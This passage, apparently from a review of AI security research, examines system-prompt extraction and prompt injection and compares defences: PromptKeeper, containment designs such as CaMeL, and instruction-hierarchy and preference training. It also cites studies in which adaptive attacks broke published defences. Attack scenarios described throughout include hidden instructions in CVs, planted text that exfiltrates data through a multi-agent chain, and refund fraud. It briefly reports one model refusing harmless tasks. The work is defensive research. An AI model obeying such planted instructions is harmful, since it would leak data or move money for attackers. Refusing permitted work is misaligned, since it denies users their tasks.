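| GPT-4 | 45.5–99.2% | 0% | 0–1.0% | 0–0.5% |
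| GPT-4.1 | 28.7–80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0–2.0% |

The single instruction stopped every attack on the two GPT models but did little to protect Gemma-2. These figures need some caution because, under that defence, all three kinds of request have exactly the same success rate for each model and collection, which would rarely happen with three separate attacks. The requests were also for a word-for-word copy, which the filter checks for.

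A filter is less effective against requests that don't make the model copy its system prompt verbatim. Hui and colleagues tested a filter that deleted any sentence matching the system prompt. Handwritten requests then recovered no prompts exactly, but the team's own method still recovered 30% of them, because its requests made the model alter each sentence in a way the attacker could reverse.

Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit from a simple instruction than Das and colleagues did. Across four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered the average similarity between extracted and true prompts from 0.72 to 0.68. A longer defence, which described known attack techniques and how to respond to them, lowered it to 0.59. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Das and colleagues' threshold counts an answer with a similarity of 0.75 as a failed attack, even though it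 reveals much of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues' attacker also changed its approach when a request failed.

Developers can also check messages before the model reads them. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that gives each message a risk score. The detector efficiently catches naive attempts made in a single message, but it is limited against attackers who adapt over several turns. The paper addresses those multi-turn attacks separately.

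### PromptKeeper

Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to detect leaks that involve no copied text. It starts from how probable the answer is, given the system prompt:

M = average of log p(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens),

taken over the tokens of the answer. In advance, the developer collects typical values of M for answers generated with the system prompt and for answers generated without it. PromptKeeper then compares how well the new answer's M fits each group. It treats the answer as a leak unless the evidence for the group without the prompt is strong enough, and the developer sets the share of leaks it may miss, normally 5%.

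Refusing to answer whenever a leak is detected would itself reveal information about the prompt, because an attacker can include a guess in a request and see whether the defence blocks the answer. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. The defence blocked guesses near 100 and let the others through. When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it instead generates a new answer from a dummy prompt, so the attacker gets no refusal to confirm that a guess was close. The dummy prompt is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions.

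The researchers tested PromptKeeper on Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store in the main test. Against requests designed to extract the prompt, it reduced similarity on Llama from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as with no system prompt (73.2). Against reconstruction from ordinary questions, it reduced similarity from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 with no system prompt. It closed less of that gap on Mistral, where similarity fell from 91.5 to 86.8, compared with 83.5 with no system prompt.

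The method adds little computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway and generates a second answer only after a suspected leak. A bigger drawback is that the second answer does not follow the developer's rules. In the shop, an answer generated from the dummy prompt would not take the £50 limit into account. Developers can reduce this problem by letting more answers through, but that makes leaks more likely. The method also needs token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide. If a product's system prompt changes with each question, developers would have to re-estimate the typical values every time.

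### Whether extraction carries over between related models

Sending the same extraction requests to a parent model and its fine-tuned descendant would directly test whether extraction carries over. No published study appears to have done this, and the nearest evidence is indirect.

Hui and colleagues used each of four separately trained models (GPT-J, OPT, Falcon and Llama 2) to build extraction requests, then tried them on the other three. The requests recovered between 63% and 100% of the prompts, so they often worked without any shared ancestry. Changing the type of system prompt mattered more. When the target prompts came from a different collection than the samples used to build the requests, success ranged from 23% to nearly 100%. The study also included Vicuna, but not in the tests of transfer between models.

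Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Alpaca-7B and version 1.3 of Vicuna-7B, are fine-tunes of Meta's first LLaMA model. The attack reached 90% overlap for 68% of prompts on Alpaca and 95% of prompts on Vicuna, so two models with the same parent can differ considerably in how much they leak. These rates combine many requests and don't show whether the same request worked on both models.

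In *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (Shu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), extraction prompts transferred less well to Llama 2 and Gemma than to GPT-3.5 and Guanaco, a fine-tune of the first LLaMA. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 1.3 turns to extract a prompt from six community fine-tunes, compared with 2.4 for other open models and 4.8 for closed ones. Fine-tuning may have weakened the six models' resistance, but the researchers did not compare them with the models they were built from, and makers market some such fine-tunes as "uncensored".

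*PRSA* (2024) reports that its method for reconstructing prompts from a model's outputs carried over between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a provider but have no published line of descent. When the target prompt was written for GPT-4, reconstructing it with GPT-3.5 gave results within 10.2% of those from GPT-4.

Almost every chat model can repeat earlier text, so a defender should expect extraction requests to work on unrelated models too. Knowing a model's ancestor may still help predict how firmly it refuses these requests, but these studies don't measure that.

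### What a leaked prompt adds to other attacks

A leaked prompt can reveal which exceptions the model allows, as well as its limits and tool names. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in more detail once the user establishes an educational purpose. An attacker who knows this can write a jailbreak that claims such a purpose. At the shop, a fraudster who learns about the £50 threshold can keep each false claim just below it.

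Li and colleagues tried to measure how much an extracted system prompt helps with prompt injection. Without one, their injection made the chatbot print a chosen phrase in 13% of attempts. With the prompt recovered by their own method, the rate was 77%. But they also changed the injection's wording between the two tests, so the increase can't all be attributed to the leak. The rate rose to 41% even with prompts from output2prompt, another extraction method, which had recovered less than 1% of the key terms.

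Extraction can also help an attacker identify the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues ran recovered prompts on six candidate models and chose the one whose answers were most like those of the service. They were right 72% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. If ancestry does help predict which attacks work, attackers can use it as well as defenders.

### The dispute over secrecy

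Some argue that developers should never treat a system prompt as a secret. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists system prompt leakage among the ten main risks for language-model applications. It advises developers to keep passwords and other credentials out of the prompt, and not to rely on the prompt to control who may do what. Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology".

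The opposing position is that prompts have commercial value and that developers can protect them well enough. Jiang and colleagues argue that when a product uses a model that anyone can rent, as many do, the prompt is often a greater competitive advantage than the model. Hui and colleagues found that 55% of 7,165 applications on Poe kept their prompts confidential. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* found no evidence of an obvious trade-off between a model's performance and the security of its prompt, and reports that two defences that need no further training significantly reduced extraction.

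The protection a system prompt needs depends on what it contains. A password is lost after one successful extraction, and an attacker can try many times, so even the low rates that Das and colleagues measured would not make it safe. A developer who wants to slow down competitors can accept some leakage, and PromptKeeper offers evidence that slowing them down is possible, at least on small models against direct and disguised requests.

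Even that protection may not last, because one person can publish a leaked prompt for everyone. Li and colleagues took some of their commercial prompts from public collections of leaked ones. Prompts in software that runs on the customer's computer are harder still to protect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed all 6,973 tokens of its system prompt when Zheng and colleagues asked for it. Other people had already recovered prompts for its subagents by taking apart the installed software.

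A competitor may not need the exact text either, because ordinary answers reveal much of what a prompt does. The shop can reasonably try to keep its wording private, but it should put the £50 limit in the code of the refund tool. A customer who recovers the prompt might then learn the limit but could not use the assistant to exceed it.

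## The view that the weakness cannot be removed from the model and must be contained

When the refund tool enforces the £50 limit, ordinary code upholds the shop's rule, whatever a customer gets the model to say. Some researchers and security officials think protection against prompt injection ultimately has to work this way. They expect that training will never make a model reliably tell instructions from data. In their view, developers should therefore assume that attackers will sometimes take control of the model, and should limit what those attackers can then do.

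### One channel for instructions and data

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents a model's input as a single sequence, p‖d, which joins the developer's prompt p to the data d. Whoever writes d can put instructions in it.

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. If a shop's website pastes a customer's search words into a database command, the database may run them as code. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, a command with an empty slot that the customer's words fill only as a value. The database never executes those words, even if they are valid code.

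*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why this remedy does not work for prompt injection. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that a database handles instructions and data differently, while in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, the CV can contain hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never stop such attacks as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He also warns that many web security specialists misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it is conceptually similar to SQL injection.

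A separate slot for data would not be enough, because the model has to interpret the data to be useful. A database can store a kettle review without processing its meaning, but an assistant asked whether buyers find the kettle noisy has to interpret every review, including any instructions in it. It can't simply discard instructions, since manuals and returns policies are full of them. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and no rule of syntax can determine that. Zhou and colleagues therefore call prompt injection an inherent property of a natural-language interface. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, a review of 128 studies.

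David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable, so the people who run them can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Several papers try to turn this argument into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that meet three conditions. Trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal representations, no tamper-proof mechanism keeps them apart, and decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool come out of the same computation. They then ask whether such a model can guarantee that these decisions depend on what the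 untrusted text means and not on how somebody encoded it. For a system prompt s and two texts u and u′ with the same meaning, the requirement is

decision(s, u) = decision(s, u′).

A request in Base64 should therefore get the same decision as the same request in plain English.

The proof first shows that a model cannot always work out from its representations whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

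error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of representations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They certainly overlap where the text enters the model, because both kinds of text use the same words. Depending on the tokenizer, between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. For deeper layers the overlap is an assumption, which measurements on one Llama model support. The second part of the proof is about training. Developers can train a model on only finitely many encodings of a request, and the number of possible encodings is unlimited, so correct decisions on the first group do not guarantee correct decisions on the rest.

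The result is weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. The last step of the proof concludes that the requirement fails for some pair of texts, but the premises show only that it is not guaranteed to hold. The requirement also differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed a planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it. When Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on two small models, both models refused all of them, although the wording of the answers changed.

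The theorem also does not cover some designs. One, recommended by supporters of containment, is a policy engine outside the model. Others would change the model itself, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives instruction tokens and data tokens different numerical forms, starting at the first layer. An attacker cannot forge this distinction by typing text, but the model must still learn to act on it. The proof therefore applies to today's usual architecture and leaves open whether a different one could remove the weakness.

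A second theorem is about wrappers, programs that rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a wrapper cannot have all three of these properties:

- similar prompts get similar rewrites (continuity);
- safe prompts stay unchanged;
- every output is safe.

If a safe prompt is changed in tiny steps into a dangerous one, its danger score rises until it crosses a limit. The wrapper must leave every prompt below the limit unchanged. Because its output cannot change abruptly between nearly identical prompts, it must also leave a prompt exactly at the limit unchanged, so at least one prompt gets through without becoming strictly safe. For clearly unsafe prompts to get through too, the score must rise faster near the limit than the wrapper can lower it.

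Software has checked this proof, but it does not cover many real defences. A filter that blocks some messages and passes others is discontinuous, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the architecture, output filters and human review from its scope.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) presents its own impossibility theorem but notes that a guard can make infinitely many errors without its average error exceeding any particular level. It also notes that the theorem does not determine how likely a successful attack is or how much harm it would do. These proofs give the shop a reason not to let the model's judgement alone decide who gets paid, but they do not establish whether one malicious message in ten would succeed or one in ten million.

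### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who hijacks a model can use every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that does not depend on a model's answer. He passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. Logs of failed tool calls can give early warning, since attackers usually have to refine an attack. David C says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

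*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a strict version of this rule. If a monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, then injections that make a single call are harmless, whatever the agent's plan was. The theorem requires the tools to stay withdrawn, but an assistant that serves one customer after another has to get them back, so the paper needs a separate theorem for such loops. The rule is also too restrictive for the shop, because its assistant could not pay any refund after reading the delivery note on the order.

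### CaMeL, a planner that never reads the data

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that acts and one that reads. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, developed the idea into CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how it works:

1. A language model called the planner receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the untrusted text.
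2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and returns a value of the kind requested, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
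5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The program fetches the messages in a chat channel, has the reader find Bob's address in them, and sends Bob a message. Text planted in the channel cannot add a step to this program, because the planner never reads it, but it can still make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The label on the address marks it as coming from an untrusted channel, so a policy can block the message.

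CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so a long program may run almost to the end before its last step is blocked. CaMeLoT, an extension, checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a map of which steps can follow which, and tests every path against a set of rules. One rule, for example, forbids payments whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries again. The map lets loops repeat any number of times, which keeps it finite but makes CaMeLoT reject some safe programs.

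A different gap opens when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to each of three agents: a coordinator, a database reader and a message sender. The user asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. This instruction did not change the coordinator's or the database reader's program. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the message sender. That agent's planner treats every request as trusted, so it added a step that sent the email.

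The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents by separate routes, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The planner fixes the wording in advance and the data goes into a slot, much as in a parameterised query.

### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used test in which an agent performs tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel accounts while some tool results contain planted instructions. It measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks reach their goal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance.

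Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and combined its 97 tasks with 35 attack goals into 949 test cases per model. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the results measure the effect of separating the planner from the data.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
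|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Almost all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite's low rate may not show resistance to attack, since a model that fails at most ordinary tasks may fail at the attacker's too.

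GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the newest models no longer need containment. The attacks in the test may be too weak, and adaptive attackers in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because features of the test resembled attacks, so its results may not match its behaviour in a real product.

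CaMeL also made the agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a substantial loss of task completion on their version of AgentDojo, with smaller losses for the two strongest models. On AssetOpsBench, a test built around industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes the need for a step became clear only from the result of an earlier one, and the program did not include it.

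AgentDojo's tasks are fairly easy for designs like CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo contained 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on average. Its own programs for operating a computer through its screen needed 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, because the planner had to prepare for windows and pop-ups it could not see. The paper also tested an isolated agent built around Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks that the model had completed without isolation. The agent solved 28% of them in one attempt and 57% when one success in five attempts was enough. The paper's headline claim of keeping "up to 57%" of performance uses the second figure.

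Other forms of containment also reduce task completion on AgentDojo. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits which actions an agent is authorized to take. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this lowered completion by 13.9 percentage points under strict rules and 8.6 points in an interactive mode.

### What containment does for the shop

If the shop adopted CaMeL, a customer's message about a broken kettle might lead the planner to write this program:

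```
order = look_up_order(this_customer)
damaged = reader("Does this note report damage?", order.delivery_note)
if damaged: refund(order.number, order.price)
else: pass_to_staff(order.number)
```

The shop would add a policy to the refund tool. The order must belong to the logged-in account, the amount must be the price in the order record and no more than £50, and the money must go back to the original card.

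This stops several kinds of fraud by strangers. If a stranger uses a delivery note to request £400 or a refund on somebody else's order, the request has no effect on the program, because the reader can only answer yes or no. Asking for another customer's address in a planted review also fails, because no step sends an address anywhere.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but a shop's customer may be a fraudster. A customer who claims to be a member of staff might get the planner to write a program that refunds £400. Separating the planner from the data does not prevent this, so the shop depends on the policy, which blocks the payment regardless of what the program contains.

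Neither part stops a false claim made within the rules. If the buyer can write "arrived broken" in the delivery note, the reader answers yes and the shop refunds a £45 kettle that works. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker can choose among the program's existing paths but cannot add a new one. In their tests, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice led an agent to the attacker's website, because the program had a step for dealing with cookie notices. *Bounded Agents* describes 14 cases in which the attacker's action was of the same type as the action the user requested, so a rule about types of action could not separate them. The shop would have the same problem with human staff, but it can limit the loss, for example by capping refunds per account.

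Containment also cannot stop a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks whether the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry, and a planted review falsely states that it does. The reader extracts this claim and the assistant passes it on. No tool moves money or data, so the policies have nothing to block. The labels would let the shop show that the claim came from a review, which might make the customer more careful.

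### Objections

People also confuse instructions with data. A hotel receptionist may hand over a room key because of a forged note, yet hotels still employ receptionists. The objection is that it is therefore unreasonable to demand a guarantee from a model when nobody demands one from staff. Supporters of containment can accept the comparison, because employers also limit what their staff can do. The shop's clerks, for example, may need a manager's approval for a large refund. An attacker can also easily try thousands of messages on an assistant, and can reuse a successful one on every product with the same model and similar safeguards. Still, the fact that a model can confuse instructions with data does not by itself determine how much containment a task needs. If a model were misled by planted text less often than a careful employee, strict isolation would be hard to justify for low-stakes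 work.

Containment is harder when the task is to do what a document says, such as fixing the fault described in a bug report or working through a checklist that arrived by email. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that designs like CaMeL are fundamentally limited when untrusted data specifies the actions. But they argue that many tasks depend on the data less than they seem to, since a planner can often prepare branches for the likely cases. Using the document to choose among actions the user has already allowed is safer than letting it add new ones.

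For the remaining cases, an agent can ask a person to approve the step. Too many requests would be tiresome, and people may start to approve them without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tries to reduce these requests with PRUDENTIA, an agent that asks only when a tool call fails a policy check. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks without any approval than FIDES, an earlier agent that also tracks where information came from. PRUDENTIA's overall completion rate was similar or better.

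Containment also depends on software that can have its own faults. CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, so a value determined by untrusted text may keep a trusted label. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. Programmers can correct it in the code, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore.

None of this helps against a jailbreak when the harm is the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, because there is no tool to withhold. The remaining control outside the model is a filter on the request or the answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that under standard cryptographic assumptions, both kinds of filter face computational barriers that may be insurmountable. It concludes that developers cannot make a powerful, untrusted model safe by leaving the judgement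 to separate filters. For harmful text, this result suggests that defenders need to work on the model itself rather than rely on containment.

Supporters of containment can reply that they never claimed to solve jailbreaks. The single-channel argument is about text from people who have no right to instruct the model, whereas jailbreaks usually come from the user, who has that right. This reply keeps the argument consistent, but any company that offers a capable model to the public must still rely on training and filters against jailbreaks.

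## The view that training and filtering can make attacks rare enough

Developers have to rely on training and filters against jailbreaks. Some expect the same methods to make prompt injection rare enough that a business can tolerate the attacks that remain. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out, because none of them establishes how often attacks succeed. The online shop's fraud losses are roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average cost of a success. Banks accept some card fraud on the same reasoning.

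Better training would also help where containment limits what a system can do. A model that reliably ignored planted instructions could read a document before deciding what to do, which CaMeL's planner cannot.

Developers have already blocked some well-known attacks. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that a popular role-play prompt worked on GPT-4 for 75% of harmful requests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried three famous role-play prompts on newer models, with five attempts per request. None succeeded on more than 1% of requests to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, while plain harmful requests succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. The famous prompts probably did worse than plain requests because safety training now covers them. But another attack, which hides the request inside a structured task, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude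 Sonnet 4 with 36 attempts. The dispute is about whether developers can block attacks they have not yet seen.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

An instruction hierarchy is the ranking that role markers are meant to convey, from the system prompt down to tool results. To teach it, trainers write conversations in which instructions conflict. For example, the system prompt forbids refunds above £50 and the user demands £400, or the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate a correct answer, usually the one it would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a grader rewards those that respect the ranking. The training set also needs conversations in which the user's request fits the developer's rules, because otherwise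 the model could score well by ignoring users.

*Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a set of such conflicts, with graders written as ordinary Python code. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Mini this way and then gave it a safety policy in its system prompt. Its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it remained as helpful as before. It also resisted instructions planted in tool results better. This supports the hope that a model can learn the ranking as a general skill and apply it to attacks that were not in its training.

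Training does not always make attacks rare. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model, to follow an instruction hierarchy. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five fixed types of injection against it on AgentDojo, and the attacks succeeded in 47% of cases on average.

### SecAlign and preference training

SecAlign, a 2025 method, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input. The input x contains a planted instruction. The preferred answer y⁺ does what the user asked, and the rejected answer y⁻ obeys the planted text. The usual form of preference training then minimises

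loss = −log σ( β × [ log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the training holds the model near the original. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely and the hijacked one less likely, compared with where it started. An earlier method called StruQ used supervised training, which shows the model only correct answers and never penalises a hijacked one directly.

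A later version, Meta-SecAlign, also gives tool results a separate role in the chat template. He and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with the five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 13.5% for the original model. However, without any attack, the agent completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%.

### Filters before and after the model

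A filter leaves the main model unchanged. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, that scores each new text. An input classifier checks text before the main model reads it. An output classifier usually checks the question and the answer together, because an innocent question can draw a harmful answer and an odd-looking one may not. For an agent, the input classifier also has to check tool results.

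The developer chooses the score above which the filter blocks a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest messages. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are attempted fraud. A filter that catches 90% of frauds and flags 1% of honest messages would block nine frauds and about 100 honest messages a day.

Developers can combine filters with training. If planted text hijacks the model 5% of the time, the filter misses 10% of attacks, and the two failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attempts get through. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 jailbreaks. They found that no single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Their attacks were single messages from a user, so the result does not cover planted text or long conversations.

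### The figures developers publish

Developers report some of their security tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. The figures mean little without the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. Anthropic gives both for some of its tests. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in May.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
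|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser agent | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Mythos Preview, browser agent | 1 | 5.9% | – |

Opus 4.6 resists every attack in some settings and fails often in others. The safeguards around Opus 4.8 make far more difference than the change from one model generation to the next. Nearly a third of attempts succeeded against the model alone, compared with one in 200 against the protected product.

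Anthropic's next model did better in a test of indirect injection by the security firm Gray Swan, according to the card's results quoted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). The quoted passage gives one rate for each model and doesn't separate results by safeguards.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
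| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

These are the best published numbers supporting the view that attacks will become rare. Anthropic reduced the rate by more than half in about two months. Its lead over other companies is less certain, because Anthropic chose which results to put in its own card. OpenAI's rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models do not always have much lower rates.

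The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser-agent scenarios. Opus 4.8 had also reached zero across 129 environments, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, so the Opus 5 result may apply to the model with its safeguards and not to the model alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

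OpenAI's results are harder to compare. Its card for GPT-5.5 reported a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the injection came through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. Citing internal and external testing, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. A buyer can't calculate a risk from that comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns, about its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same caution applies to any injection test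 that records no successful attacks.

An older comparison in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan succeeded up to 92% of the time on models such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### From one attempt to two hundred

With its safeguards on, the Opus 4.8 browser agent failed in 0.5% of attempts. Using the formula for repeated tries, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is

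1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attack success rate that looks negligible for one message can be unacceptable for a public service. Halving the rate from 0.5% to 0.25% would still leave a 39% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would need a rate of about one in 3,900.

In the published figures, repeating an attack raises its chance of success by less than it would if attempts were independent. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, that rate would rise to 38% after ten and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, a single-attempt rate of 0.2% would rise to 3.0% after 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

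One reason is that some tasks are more vulnerable than others. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 99 are completely safe and one is weak, so that half of all attacks on it succeed. The average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one task at random and makes 200 attempts on it has only about a 1% chance of success, because the task is almost certainly safe. If the attacker instead spreads the 200 attempts evenly over the tasks, two of them reach the weak task and the chance of success is 75%. The same average can therefore mean very little danger or a great deal, depending on whether attackers can try many different tasks.

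Attackers also learn from failures, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. Defenders can learn from these attempts too, and the shop could limit how often an account opens a chat or have staff check accounts whose messages keep triggering the filter. An attacker who plants text in a review may get no feedback unless they can first practise on the shop's assistant as an ordinary customer.

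### Testing defences with attackers who adapt

The main objection to the optimistic view is that its evidence comes from tests with weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They argued that those evaluations had used fixed lists of old attacks, or search programs not adapted to the defence.

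All their automated attacks run in a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores the system's response to each, and uses the most promising to produce the next candidates. In one version, reinforcement learning updates the model that writes the attacks. In another, a language model rewrites earlier candidates in a process resembling natural selection, with up to 800 queries per scenario. On one defence, the researchers used a gradient method like that of Zou and colleagues. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

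They broke almost everything. Attacks succeeded on every tested case of StruQ and on 100% of harmful requests to a model protected by Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks. The makers of Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, and the search attack reached 96%. The results for defences placed around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show what each one achieved, and at what cost:

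| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting: marks off untrusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching: repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard: classifier | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor: Google's own filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
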